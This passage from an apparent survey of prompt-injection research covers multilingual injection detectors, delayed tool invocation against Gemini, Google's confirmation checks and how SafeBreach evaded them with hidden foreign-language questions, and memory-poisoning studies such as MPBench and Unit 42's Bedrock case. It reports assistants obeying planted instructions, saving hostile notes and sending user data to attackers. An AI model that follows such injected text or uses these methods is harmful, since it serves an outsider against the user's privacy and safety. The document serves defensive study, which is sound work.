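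The best version combines two classifiers. One is a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5 1.5B, a small multilingual language model, which gives a probability p_t that the text contains an injection. The other gives a probability p_l based only on short sequences of characters. The detector takes a weighted average,

p = α·p_t + (1 − α)·p_l,

with α chosen on separate validation data.

The combined detector reached an F1 score of 0.92. A detector that flagged every document would have scored 0.83, because about 71 percent of the test documents contained an attack. The combined detector caught 89 percent of attacks and flagged about 11 percent of harmless documents. The language model alone caught 98 percent of attacks but flagged about 53 percent of harmless documents. Adding the character sequences therefore removed most of the false alarms but lowered recall by nine points.

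Muhtadi and Tazwar suspect that character sequences work well partly because the attacks come from templates, which leave recognisable traces. Machine translation may also leave traces. A detector that relies on these traces would do worse against an injection that someone writes in Bangla from scratch.

Muhtadi and Tazwar also used the detector to screen documents before they reached seven language models. When it flagged a document, the software added a security warning to the model's instructions but still passed the document to the model. The table shows the attack success rate, which is the share of injected documents whose instruction the model followed.

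| Attack success rate | English | Bangla |
|---|---|---|
| Seven models, no detector | 31.1% | 26.0% |
| Seven models, with detector | 21.2% | 20.2% |
| Qwen3.5 9B, no detector | 41.1% | 45.0% |
| Qwen3.5 9B, with detector | 10.7% | 32.7% |

The detector caught nearly nine in ten attacks, but their success rate fell by only about a third in English and a fifth in Bangla. Models evidently often followed the hidden instruction despite the warning. If the software had withheld every flagged document, the English rate would have fallen to about 3 percent, assuming the missed attacks succeeded as often as the others. But it would also have withheld about one in nine harmless documents.

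Qwen3.5 9B had the largest improvement. With the detector, it ignored more injected instructions but also stopped doing the work the user had asked for. The share of cases in which it both resisted the attack and completed the user's task fell from 19 percent to 2 percent. Its performance on harmless documents hardly changed.

### Translated tests and fixed attacks

Nearly all of these tests use machine-translated English attacks, and the choice of translator can change the result more than the choice of language. Alanova and colleagues translated the same prompts with Google Translate and with a small open model. Without any filter, Qwen3 4B gave harmful answers to 42.8 percent of the small model's Russian translations and 12.0 percent of Google's. In Arabic, the rates were 28.0 and 7.2 percent. This is unexpected because poor translations usually weaken an attack. The result needs checking,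 since several rows in the same set of results are identical for different models, which suggests copying errors.

The highest detection rates come from tests with few languages. Sentra-Guard was tested on five, the codebook on four and MIPIAD on two. X-Guard was tested on 132, by far the most, and its overall accuracy was only 70 percent. These figures measure different things on different data, so they do not show which detector is best, but they suggest that a detection rate from a few well-resourced languages is a poor guide to performance in other languages.

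Test and training data also often share a source, which makes detection easier. Sentra-Guard's near-perfect results in English are hard to interpret for this reason. Hasan and colleagues report that it missed one of 24,145 harmful test prompts, but they also say they kept 15 percent of their main collection, HarmBench-28K, for testing. If that collection holds about 28,000 prompts, as its name suggests, 15 percent is only about 4,200. They also describe a second collection both as training data and as reserved for testing. Some prompts may therefore have appeared in both training and testing.

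HaloGuard's developers took more care over this in their own data, keeping each prompt, its harmless counterpart and all of its translations together in either the training or the test data. Otherwise, a filter could train on the English version of a prompt and then recognise the Thai version in the test, which would make its performance in Thai look better than it is.

None of the published multilingual results come from adaptive attacks. An adaptive attacker could look for the language that a translator handles worst, or write an instruction unlike anything in the codebook. HaloGuard's developers run an ongoing competition in which outsiders attack an agent behind the filter, but all submissions must be in English. The developers retrain the filter on the attacks that succeed.

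Apart from MIPIAD, these detectors are also poorly suited to stopping indirect injection, because they look for harmful subjects. A filter that recognised every harmful subject in all 132 languages could still miss the sentence in the project plan, which is an attack only because of who wrote it. Rules based on a text's origin can take that into account.

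## Instructions that wait for a later message in the same conversation

In late 2023, Google's Gemini, then called Bard, already disabled some tools after reading untrusted text. The restriction lasted for one turn (a user's message and everything the assistant does in response), so an instruction set to take effect in the next turn could get past it. Security researchers call this technique delayed tool invocation.

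### How the restriction lapses

The attack through the shared project plan takes two turns. While the assistant reads and summarises the plan, the software withholds the mail and calendar tools. The sentence the editor added stays in the context after the summary, and its instruction takes effect only when the user sends the next message.

The user then sends an ordinary reply or asks another question. No outside text arrives in this turn, so the software makes the tools available again. The model follows the earlier sentence and writes a tool call that sends the user's appointments to the attacker. The software carries it out because the turn began with a message from the user.

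Let U(k) be 1 if untrusted text enters the context in turn k, and 0 if it does not. In turn t, Gemini's rule withheld sensitive tools if U(t) = 1. A rule for the whole conversation would withhold them, or ask the user first, if

max U(k) = 1, taken over all k ≤ t.

In the second turn of the example, U(2) is 0 but the maximum is still 1, so only the longer rule stops the mail.

The shorter rule treats the most recent speaker as the source of the intention. This is usually correct, since a person who asks an assistant to mail a file wants it mailed, but a user's message can also trigger an action the user never mentioned.

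However, the longer rule requires more confirmations, which makes careless approval more likely. Suppose a user asks for a summary of new mail each morning and then makes ten more requests in the same conversation, four of which need sensitive tools. The one-turn rule allows all four without confirmation, while the longer rule requires the user to confirm each one, even though the mail was almost certainly harmless.

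### The confused deputy problem

Security engineers knew about this kind of failure long before language models. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) described an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler had permission to write files in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system confirmed that the compiler could write there and let it overwrite the billing records.

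The compiler was a deputy with authority from two sources, the company's to write the statistics and the user's to write the debugging output. Hardy thought the fundamental problem was that the compiler could not keep the two apart. His solution was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and permits its holder to write to it. A user would have to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user with no right to the billing file would have no capability for that file to give.

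An assistant is a deputy in the same sense. It has the user's authority over mail and documents, and it takes in text from people who have no such authority. It is harder to fix than the compiler because a language model receives everyone's words in one sequence, whereas the compiler received the user's file name separately from its own. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C therefore calls models "inherently confusable" and advises developers to limit what a confused model can do.

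David C recommends dropping a model's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing, a rule that came out of an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. While reading the project plan, the assistant could then do only what the plan's editors may do, which doesn't include sending the user's mail. The rule must also specify when full privileges return. If they return with the user's next message, the rule fails in the same way as Gemini's, because the editor's sentence is still in the context and the model is still processing it.

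### Rehberger's reports on Gemini

*Google Gemini*, a 2024 post on security researcher Johann Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, describes how he found the one-turn rule and its limit. In November 2023 he noticed that injected text could make the assistant call several tools at once, including the flights, hotels and YouTube tools, but the assistant never called the Workspace tool, which reads a user's mail and documents. Rehberger concluded that Google had foreseen the danger and withheld that tool in any turn that brought in untrusted data.

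He then sent himself an email containing an instruction for the following turn. After Gemini had processed the email, his next request triggered the Workspace tool, which found a document in his Drive and copied its text into the chat, although he had never asked for the document.

The text stayed in his own chat. Google had already blocked such attacks from sending data out through image loading, so Rehberger, writing on Embrace The Red, rated the immediate impact as limited. He warned that the impact would be high if another route for sending data out appeared or if Google added tools that could write or send. He reported the problem to Google in November 2023, and Google confirmed that it was tracking the issue.

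By the end of 2024 Gemini had a tool of that kind, which saved facts about the user for later conversations. Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*, from February 2025, reports that Google had apparently restricted the memory tool in the same way and that the same delay bypassed the restriction. Rehberger uploaded a document, asked for a summary and gave an everyday reply to the question at the end of the summary. Gemini saved several false facts about him, including his age, and later repeated the false age when he asked.

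Google rated this risk as low in both likelihood and impact, but said the product team might still fix it. Rehberger replied that the effect on an individual could be significant, since false notes may influence later answers and decisions. He recommended that Gemini ask for confirmation before saving any memory, and that it also ask before using any sensitive tool once untrusted data has entered the conversation.

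### Fourteen scenarios in "Invitation Is All You Need"

Later in 2025, Nassi, Cohen and Yair reached a different view of the likelihood in a larger study, *Invitation Is All You Need*. Using only their own accounts, they attacked Gemini's web and mobile apps and Google Assistant by placing instructions in calendar invitations, emails and shared documents. The attacker needed the victim's email address but no special equipment.

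Gemini had a further safeguard by then. A central model, the orchestrator, passes tasks to separate agents for services such as the calendar, mail and smart-home devices. Each agent's context is private, and only the orchestrator can start another agent, so an instruction that reaches the calendar agent cannot directly start the smart-home agent. But the orchestrator receives the calendar agent's output. An instruction copied into that output could remain there until the user's next message, when the orchestrator would start the smart-home agent.

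Nassi and colleagues sorted 14 scenarios into five classes and rated the risk of each.

| Class | Scenarios, with rated risk |
|---|---|
| Short-term context poisoning: changes what the assistant tells the user | Offensive content (high), spam (medium), phishing (very high) |
| Long-term memory poisoning: changes its saved notes | Disinformation (low) |
| Tool misuse: uses other tools of the agent that read the text | Deleting or adding calendar events (medium) |
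| Automatic agent invocation: starts a different agent | Opening windows (critical), turning on a boiler (high), switching lights (high) |
| Automatic app invocation: starts other apps on the phone | Downloading a file (medium), locating the user (high), streaming video of the user (critical), stealing meeting titles (very high), stealing emails (critical), a self-spreading worm (critical) |

They carried out 11 of these themselves. They inferred phishing from the spam attack and the worm from the theft of emails, and they relied on Rehberger's report for disinformation. The paper says that 73 percent of the threats are high to critical, but 10 of 14 is 71 percent. The higher figure may come from counting the video attack twice, once for invitations and once for email, which would give 11 of 15.

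The risk method comes from a standard for car security. Impact is the worst of four kinds of harm (financial, operational, safety and privacy). Likelihood is the average of six scores from 0 to 3, where a higher score means an easier attack. For most of the scenarios, the scores for equipment, expertise, window of opportunity, knowledge, preparation time and user interaction give

(3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2) / 6 = 2.5,

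which is just above the 2.4 needed for "very likely". The rating would survive a slightly harsher judgment, because lowering one score by a point makes these attacks "likely" and still leaves ten of the 14 at high or above.

The paper labels its scale "Likelihood/Practicality", but practicality is the better word because none of the six scores measures how often anyone attempts the attack. An attack can be easy to carry out and still rare, which explains part of the disagreement with Google over false memories. Like Google, Nassi and colleagues gave that scenario a low overall risk, but they called it very likely, while Google called it unlikely.

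Nassi and colleagues reported their findings to Google in February 2025, and the company asked for 90 days to prepare its defences. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes five layers: classifiers for hostile instructions, reminders to the model to keep to the user's task, removal of suspicious links, confirmation of risky actions, and notices to users about blocked attacks. According to the researchers, these layers were either ineffective or not yet in place when they ran their tests. In a statement printed in their paper, Google says that it then extended confirmations to actions involving Workspace data, other apps and devices, and that it reran the original attacks and many variations to test its defences. Google also calls the scenarios "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed the attacks on the live product.

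The paper also proposes a test that does not depend on who spoke last. The software compares what the assistant would do with and without the outside text. If the results differ, it asks the user to confirm the action. This would catch the planted instruction in any later turn, if the software tracks which text came from outside. It would also interrupt many legitimate requests in which the outside text is supposed to affect the result, such as adding a meeting described in an email to the calendar.

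With a full set of such measures, Nassi and colleagues estimate that no threat would remain above medium. They assume that an attacker would then need specialist knowledge, a cluster of graphics processors and months of preparation. Their new likelihood score is 7/6 (about 1.17), just under the 1.2 limit for "unlikely". Raising any of the six scores by one point would return six of the threats to high.

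### Whether the user's participation lowers the risk

A developer can argue that the attack is unlikely because the victim must ask the assistant about the attacker's text, continue the same conversation, reply in a way that meets the condition, and overlook anything odd. Rehberger concedes part of this, calling his memory attack partly social engineering, which means tricking a person rather than a machine. In his demonstration, an attentive user could have noticed the planted instruction in Gemini's summary or the notice that appeared when Gemini saved the memory.

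These steps are how people normally use an assistant. Nassi and colleagues call their attack "1/2-click" because it needs an action from the victim, but one that most people perform several times a day. Google's help page, *How Gemini Apps help protect users from malicious content & prompt injection*, describes a user who "unintentionally references" the hostile content. The need for a victim to act protects people when they can learn not to take that action, such as typing a password into a strange website, but it isn't useful to advise them not to answer their assistant.

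The need for user participation also protects a single user better than a large group. In an invented example, an attacker sends an invitation to 1,000 people. Thirty percent of them ask the assistant about their calendar in time, half of those then send a message that meets the instruction's condition, and the model follows the instruction in 40 percent of these cases. Each recipient's risk is only 6 percent, but the attack succeeds against 60 people, and sending more invitations takes almost no effort.

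Users can get some protection from a calendar setting that automatically accepts invitations only from people they know. Nassi and colleagues point out that Google warns users that this setting may reveal to senders that they are not in the user's contacts, which could discourage some people from using it. The setting also does little against a jealous spouse or a colleague, who may well be a contact and can try again if an attempt fails.

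These attacks depend on the user sending a later message, so it is reasonable to expect fewer successes per attempt. But a user who replies politely to a calendar summary has not agreed to an action such as opening a window.

A single success on the live Gemini service proves that a deployed product could fail, which a test on a laboratory copy would not. The demonstrations cannot show how often such attacks happen, because the researchers attacked only themselves. They also give no attack success rate, because neither Rehberger nor Nassi and colleagues say how many attempts they made.

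The little evidence on real-world use of delayed instructions suggests that it was rare. Engadget's *Researchers hacked Google Gemini to take control of a smart home* quotes Andy Wen, a security director at Google Workspace, who in August 2025 called real-world prompt injection "exceedingly rare". Google can observe far more of Gemini's traffic than outsiders can, but it has an interest in reassuring its customers. It may also miss delayed actions, because they resemble the user's own requests in the records. OECD's *Hackers Exploit Prompt Injection to Corrupt Google Gemini's Memory*, an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, classes Rehberger's memory attack as a hazard rather than an incident because it took place only in controlled research.

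### The repaired check and SafeBreach's follow-up

Or Yair, one of the three researchers behind the 2025 study, later tested Google's fixes for his employer, the security company SafeBreach. SafeBreach's *Gemini's Secret Affair* (June 2026) reports that the old technique failed in every attempt. The company does not say how many attempts there were, which matters because even after 20 failures in a row, the true success rate could still plausibly be as high as 14 percent.

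Yair inferred by trial and error that the new check probably compared the user's latest message with Gemini's latest output and allowed a sensitive action only if the two made sense together. If Gemini had just asked whether to open the window and the user agreed, the window opened. This is a much better test of intention than the one-turn rule, because a polite reply to a calendar summary no longer authorises a sensitive action.

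The check still relied on the user having understood the question in the conversation's record. Yair made Gemini produce two questions, one about the sensitive action and one harmless. In one version, the question about the action was in a language the user did not know. In another, it appeared on the screen in a form that Gemini's voice output skipped, so someone listening while driving would not hear it. When the user agreed to the harmless question, the check counted the answer as consent to the sensitive action.

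Switching languages usually helps an attacker get text past a filter, but here it hid the text from the user. The participation argument relies on the user's attention, which was little help because the user heard nothing suspicious and at most a stray sentence in a foreign language. Voice assistants also make the necessary reply more likely, because Gemini turns on the microphone whenever it asks a question.

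The attack text arrived in notifications from messaging apps, so anyone who could send the victim a message could deliver it. Yair again opened windows and started a video stream from the victim's phone. There is no sign that he needed the graphics processors that attackers were expected to need in the 2025 study. SafeBreach reported the results on August 17, 2025, less than two months after Google's statement on its repairs. The study's estimate of the remaining risk now looks too low, although it has not been tested directly because Google had not adopted every measure on the study's list.

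Google confirmed on November 14, 2025 that improvements to its content classifier had stopped the attacks. TechRepublic's *Malicious WhatsApp, Slack Alerts Could Have Exposed Millions of Android Users* reports that researchers found no evidence that attackers had exploited the flaw. SafeBreach mentions no change to the check itself. A better classifier can block the planted text before it takes effect, but it is still a filter that has to recognise the text in whatever language it arrives. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes for Google that indirect prompt injection is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on" from. He adds that Google can update fixed rules, such as confirmations and limits on combining tools, faster than it can retrain a model.

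A stricter confirmation step would use ordinary software to write the question from the tool call rather than from the model's output. The software would state the action and its target in the user's own language, and read them aloud if the user is listening rather than reading. The user might still approve a harmful action carelessly, but the attacker could no longer control how the question is worded.

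Yair also used the hidden question to make Gemini save a false name for the user and set up a daily task to read out recent messages. In the 2025 study, attempts to make Gemini save a memory or schedule a recurring task through delayed invocation had failed. Rehberger had made it save a memory a few months before that study, so Google may have tightened the memory tool in between. Because Gemini's memory belongs to the user's account, a note planted through a phone would also reach the user's computer and smart speaker, in conversations that had never contained the attacker's message.

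## Instructions stored in memory for later sessions

Many assistants now have persistent memory, meaning they store notes in one session and read them in later ones. In memory poisoning, an attacker gets an assistant to store false or hostile notes. A poisoned note can take effect weeks later, in a conversation that never contained the attacker's text. These attacks belong to Chu's class T3.

### The memory cycle

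A memory system writes a note during one session, stores it, retrieves it in a later session and gives it to the model to use. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) describe this cycle with two equations. Let U be what the user supplies in one session (a request and any attached document), and let M be the notes already in the store. A writer W produces new notes, and the store becomes

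M′ = M ∪ W(U, M).

In a later session the user supplies U′. A retriever R selects notes from the store, and the model G uses them in its response:

y = G(U′, R(U′, M′)).

The user supplies the attacker's document in the earlier session but not in the later one, so only the note saved in memory carries the attack forward. A filter that checks everything the user supplies in the later session will therefore find nothing wrong.

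Assistants differ in which model writes to memory. In ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, the assistant's own model saves information by calling a memory tool. In Mem0, a memory system that developers can add to their own assistants, a separate model selects what to save from the conversation. It may do this after the assistant has replied, in which case a defence that works only during the conversation would miss it.

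Systems also differ in how they retrieve notes. Some place every note in the model's context. Others compare vectors and select the notes most similar to the user's request, or have a separate model choose the relevant ones. A hostile note has no effect in sessions where the system does not retrieve it.

### How a note loses its origin

Suppose the hostile editor claims in the shared project plan that the user wants copies of all appointments sent to an outside scheduling office. While the assistant is reading the plan, the software can still trace the claim to a shared document. The assistant then saves a note that the user sends copies of appointments to the scheduling office, without recording where the claim came from. Three weeks later, the user asks the assistant to arrange a meeting, and it copies in the outside office.

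*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge et al., 2026) traces this loss to two causes. The first is that a model cannot reliably tell which parts of its context came from which source. Summarising makes this worse because developers typically don't prompt the model to separate trusted from untrusted text, so it keeps whatever seems important. A claim may seem important just because it appears several times. The second cause is that current systems lack a robust way to keep provenance, a record of where a piece of text came from, with each note.

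Summarising can also remove the features that a filter looks for. An instruction addressed to the assistant may become a statement about the user's habits, which looks like any legitimate note. An assistant that keeps its notes in English could also turn a Yoruba instruction into an English note. A filter trained on English that missed the original sentence would then have only an ordinary-looking fact to check.

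### Four routes into memory

Dash and colleagues, most of them at Huawei Canada, distinguish four routes by what starts the writing and what determines the content.

| Route | What starts the writing | What determines the content |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit write | A direct request to save something | The request |
| Write prompted by system instructions | Text that seems to fit a standing rule, such as to save relevant information | The model's interpretation of the rule |
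| Compaction | A full context or the end of a session | The summarising prompt and the model's summary |
| Experience turned into a procedure | A completed task, a recovery from an error or a correction by the user | The agent's judgment that the steps are reusable |

Only the first route requires the attacker to include a command, which a filter may recognise. An agent with a vague rule about saving useful information may save a false company policy that a document states as fact. Procedures are a more serious target than facts because the agent follows them step by step. Some agents also revise a procedure each time they run it and treat any step that caused no error as correct, so a hostile step that runs without error may become permanent.

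To test the routes, Dash and colleagues built MPBench, a set of 3,240 attack cases. They ran it on two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, both running GPT-OSS 120B. They first checked whether the agent's memory contained the hostile instruction or a paraphrase of it. They then opened a new session with a related request and measured how often a saved note changed the agent's behavior.

| Attack | OpenClaw: saved | OpenClaw: used once saved | HERMES: saved | HERMES: used once saved |
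|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct command to save | 18.3% | 44.2% | 42.7% | 86.3% |
| Command that waits for the user's reply | 67.9% | 13.8% | 76.0% | 92.8% |
| Claim repeated until compaction | 45.1% | 11.3% | 85.2% | 69.9% |
| False fact | 8.3% | 5.9% | 64.5% | 42.1% |
| False record of a past task | 31.7% | 11.7% | 73.3% | 35.5% |
| Hostile step in a new procedure | Route absent | Route absent | 58.3% | 61.7% |

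Multiplying the two rates gives an attack's overall success rate. For the command that waits for a reply, this is about 9 percent on OpenClaw and 70 percent on HERMES. Both agents saved this kind of command more often than a direct one, OpenClaw almost four times as often. Rehberger had used the same kind of delay against Gemini's memory.

Dash and colleagues attribute the difference between the agents to their designs. HERMES saves information more readily and compacts its memory at only 2,200 characters. It also copies its stored notes into its system prompt at the start of each session, while OpenClaw reads its notes only when the model calls a search tool. The researchers conclude that agents that write and retrieve more freely are "proportionally easier to poison". Two agents are too few to show a proportional relationship, but the explanation fits the results.

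The rates could be higher in practice. In the email, Slack and web browsing cases, the hostile text arrived in a block labelled as external data, and the agent had instructions not to trust it. Real tools may not label text as clearly.

The four prompt injection filters that Dash and colleagues tested provided only partial protection. The best, PromptArmor, uses a large language model to detect injections. It caught 67.7 percent of the attacks and flagged 1 percent of harmless texts. It caught 84 percent of attacks with explicit commands or repeated claims but only 42.5 percent of those disguised as ordinary information.

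The researchers regard this weakness as structural rather than the result of a lack of suitable training data, but their results for another filter, PIGuard, suggest that training data is part of the problem. Retraining PIGuard on memory attacks raised its detection of the disguised ones from 18 to 47 percent, but also raised its false-positive rate from 0.3 to 5.3 percent.

### Injection, retrieval and use in "Hidden in Memory"

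In May 2026, Pulipaka and colleagues measured the stages separately. Their attacker controls only a document that the user gives to the assistant, and cannot access the model, the stored notes or any later conversation. The document contains a reusable text designed to make the assistant save a false note about the user. The team developed this text on other models, then combined it with many different notes and documents.

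The first experiment used 700 pairs, each with a document and a goal (the note the attacker wants saved). The documents came from 15 sources, including news articles, legal filings and computer code. In 500 pairs, the goal was to change the assistant's behaviour in conversation, for example by inventing a preference for a brand. In the other 200, it was to change how an agent used tools or carried out tasks. The team tested six models with both memory designs, where either the model saves notes with a tool or a separate manager saves them.

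To test retrieval and use, the team took 400 of the goals and started new conversations without the hostile document. Half of the new requests were on the same subject as the note, and half were unrelated. A separate model chose which notes to retrieve. The table shows the results for related requests, with behaviour goals first in each cell and agent actions second.

| Model | Saved with a memory tool | Saved by a separate manager | Retrieved | Used once retrieved |
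|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% / 97.0% | 80.4% / 61.5% | 94% / 98% | 42% / 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% / 91.5% | 75.0% / 46.5% | 92% / 96% | 54% / 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% / 6.5% | 13.6% / 5.5% | 91% / 94% | 69% / 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% / 67.0% | 54.2% / 59.0% | 90% / 95% | 83% / 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% / 81.0% | 78.8% / 65.0% | 91% / 95% | 78% / 82% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% / 88.5% | 86.4% / 82.5% | 95% / 95% | 85% / 80% |

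An attack succeeds only if all three stages do, so its overall success rate is roughly

injection × retrieval × use.

For Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a behaviour goal and a memory tool, this is

0.642 × 0.91 × 0.69 ≈ 0.40.

The same calculation gives 0.39 for GPT-5.4, although it saved almost every hostile note and Sonnet saved fewer than two-thirds. The difference in saving was offset because GPT-5.4 used the notes less often than Sonnet did. A test that measured only what the assistants saved would have made Sonnet look much safer on these goals.

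Pulipaka and colleagues also report end-to-end rates. For related requests, these range from 41.0 to 73.9 percent for behaviour goals and from 3.0 to 66.0 percent for agent actions. For unrelated requests, they are at most 1 percent for behaviour goals and 5 percent for agent actions. Multiplying the stage rates for related requests gives results close to the reported ones for behaviour goals, but for agent actions it gives 79 percent for GPT-5.4, well above the reported maximum. Multiplying assumes that the stages are independent, and it can overstate the risk if a model tends to save the notes it is less likely to use.

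The behaviour range applies only to assistants that save their own notes. If a separate manager saved the notes, Sonnet's product would be 0.136 × 0.91 × 0.69, or about 9 percent, far below the reported minimum of 41 percent.

The range of 60 to 89 percent for agent actions, highlighted in the paper's abstract, is how often a retrieved note was used, not the overall success rate. The introduction mistakenly calls it a retrieval rate, but retrieval for these requests was 94 to 98 percent.

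Even the end-to-end rates cover just one later conversation, while a note stays in memory until someone removes it. Suppose the user has three later conversations on the note's subject and each has an independent chance of going wrong. For Sonnet and behaviour goals, the chance that at least one does is

0.642 × (1 − (1 − 0.91 × 0.69)³) ≈ 0.61,

compared with 0.40 for a single conversation. Independence is again a generous assumption, because a model that ignores a note once may well ignore it again. However many conversations follow, the total cannot exceed 0.642, the chance that the assistant saved the note in the first place.

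According to Pulipaka and colleagues, a poisoned note works best when it resembles useful background for the task, such as a preference or a step in the user's usual workflow. The assistant can then follow the note while also doing what the user asked, so the user gets a plausible result and has little reason to check the memory.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved far fewer agent-action notes than the other models and more often explicitly refused to save them. Safety training may explain part of this, but the software around a model also matters. GPT-5.5 saved nearly all the behaviour notes when the team presented documents and memory tools the way OpenAI's product does, and fewer when they presented them the way Anthropic's or Google's does. The team had to reconstruct some of these setups from leaked or inferred prompts, so the actual products may save notes at different rates.

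The attack text also mattered. GPT-5.4 saved 99.4 percent of the behaviour notes with the new text, but only 3.0 percent with a text adapted from earlier research.

Pulipaka and colleagues also tried 25 attacks on each of three live products. ChatGPT (with GPT-5.4) and Claude (with Sonnet 4.6) each saved the hostile note in 24 cases, and Kimi did so in 22. The team chose these attacks from ones that had already succeeded in the main experiment, so the results confirm that the deployed products can fail this way but can't be used to estimate how often they do.

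### Defences and the adaptive attack

Pulipaka and colleagues tried to stop the model from saving hostile notes by changing its prompt. Plain hardening adds an instruction not to save notes in response to text in outside documents. In optimised hardening, software repeatedly revises that instruction to resist attacks. Marking puts labels around untrusted text and tells the model not to save notes from anything inside the labels. The last variant combines plain hardening with marking.

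The team tested each defence against the original attack and an adaptive attack. The table shows how often models with a memory tool saved the hostile behaviour notes, with the original attack listed first.

| Model | Plain hardening | Optimised hardening | Marking | Plain hardening and marking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 96.8% / 93.2% | 0% / 2.6% | 69.6% / 84.0% | 16.0% / 26.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 94.6% / 90.4% | 1.2% / 15.2% | 4.6% / 4.8% | 1.8% / 2.6% |
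| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.0% / 6.6% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 86.6% / 98.8% | 6.2% / 64.6% | 4.8% / 3.2% | 3.4% / 3.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 89.4% / 96.6% | 0.4% / 25.2% | 78.8% / 67.4% | 68.2% / 56.4% |

Optimised hardening worked well on every model against the original attack, but against the adaptive attack, Kimi's rate rose from 6.2 to 64.6 percent and DeepSeek's from 0.4 to 25.2 percent. The 25.2 figure comes from the paper's table; its text gives 21.8. No defence was best for every model. Marking worked much better than optimised hardening for Kimi but had little effect for DeepSeek.

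The adaptive attack was less effective than the original in several cases, such as against plain hardening on Sonnet. The team had adapted the text on one small model with the defences in place, not on each of the six models. An attacker who tuned it to a particular product might do better, so the low rates are not proof of lasting protection.

Neither form of hardening stopped the assistants from saving notes that users directly asked for. It is harder to handle a request to remember a deadline given in the project plan. The note is legitimate, but its content comes from an untrusted document, so a strict rule against saving anything from documents would block it.

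The team also tested two kinds of detector. The first is a separate language model that scans each document and removes the hostile passage before the assistant receives it. The best scanner, Gemma 4 26B, scored above 0.96 for locating these passages. The second is an activation probe, a small classifier that checks the model's internal activity for signs of an attack. Probes trained on only 125 documents reached an AUC above 0.95.

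An AUC of 0.95 may not be enough for a filter that must rarely block harmless text. Under the bell-curve assumption applied earlier to Prompt Guard 2, a filter with that AUC would catch only about half of the attacks at a false-positive rate of 1 percent. A probe trained on one model also did no better than chance on another until the researchers aligned the two models' activations, which raised the AUC to between 0.74 and 0.85.

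### How memory design changes exposure

Different ways of storing notes lead to different weaknesses. In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) tested an attack they call GhostWriter on five memory systems, each with four models. The agents managed a user's email and calendar, and each had built up a memory from a simulated five-day working week before a hostile email or calendar invitation arrived. The researchers ran 16 scenarios five times each.

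On average, the hostile content entered memory in about 98 percent of cases, and a retrieved note changed the agent's behaviour about 60 percent of the time (the activation rate). Three of the five systems saved the hostile content every time. The exceptions were Mem0, which extracts facts, and ExpeL, which stores records of how the agent carried out past tasks. Both rewrite the incoming text before saving it, which sometimes removes the hostile part but can also hide where an attack came from.

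ExpeL had the lowest activation rates, between 28 and 63 percent depending on the model. Torres and colleagues suggest that an agent treats ExpeL's records as past examples rather than established facts. But a conventional prompt injection worked 92 percent of the time on ExpeL, the worst result of any system, and almost never on most of the others. A developer who chose ExpeL for its resistance to false notes would therefore accept a much greater risk from conventional injections.

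The wording of the hostile message strongly affected detection. PromptArmor, using GPT-5.4 mini, flagged 85 percent of messages that gave orders but only 6 percent of those that stated false facts or made polite requests. Dash and colleagues found the same pattern with a smaller gap. Both studies suggest that these detectors respond largely to an authoritative tone, which an attacker can easily avoid.

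Torres and colleagues also built a defence, AM-Sentry, that checks notes when the agent saves them and again when it retrieves them. In its strictest version, a language model scores each proposed note on seven questions, such as whether the source is trustworthy and whether the note could change the agent's behaviour. Fixed rules then reject notes with poor scores. With both checks in place, attacks succeeded less than 12 percent of the time on three of the models and about 20 percent on Llama 3.1 8B.

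Llama handled the seven questions poorly, and without the second check it admitted 77 percent of hostile notes. The agents' performance on ordinary tasks fell only slightly. However, Torres and colleagues chose the scoring weights by intuition and did not test attackers who knew about the defence.

In a larger memory, a hostile note has to compete with more legitimate ones, which appears to give the user partial protection. In *MemPoison* (2026), increasing the store from 50 to 500 records in Mem0 and MemGPT, another memory system, lowered the corruption rate by 11 to 25 percentage points, to between 39 and 44 percent. Mem0's rate was lower, about 21 percent, when it retrieved notes by vector similarity alone. Accuracy without an attack also fell by 1 to 8 points as the store grew, so some of the protection may come from the system finding every kind of note less reliably.

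*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and Minnich, 2026) compared five memory systems on 155 long tasks, each spanning several sessions. All five were vulnerable, though the effects on later behaviour varied considerably. In these studies, no method of storing notes was enough on its own to make a system safe.

### Evidence from deployed services

*When AI Remembers Too Much*, an October 2025 report from Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrates the compaction route on a commercial platform. The team built a travel assistant with Amazon Bedrock Agents, which can summarize each session when it ends and keep the summary for up to 365 days. A user asked the assistant to read a web page containing hidden instructions. The assistant answered normally because the instructions targeted the model that writes the summary.

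That model copied the instructions into the summary, and Bedrock placed the summary among the system instructions of later sessions. When the user returned several days later to book a trip, the assistant made the booking and sent the booking details to the attacker's server. The user noticed nothing in either session. Unit 42 does not report how many attempts it made, so the demonstration gives no attack success rate.

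Unit 42 had left Bedrock's optional Guardrails filter switched off. Amazon replied that the filter's prompt-attack setting provides effective protection, and Unit 42 agrees that Amazon's built-in protections can stop this attack. But the filter still has to detect the hostile text, and AWS says its filters are ineffective in languages they do not support.

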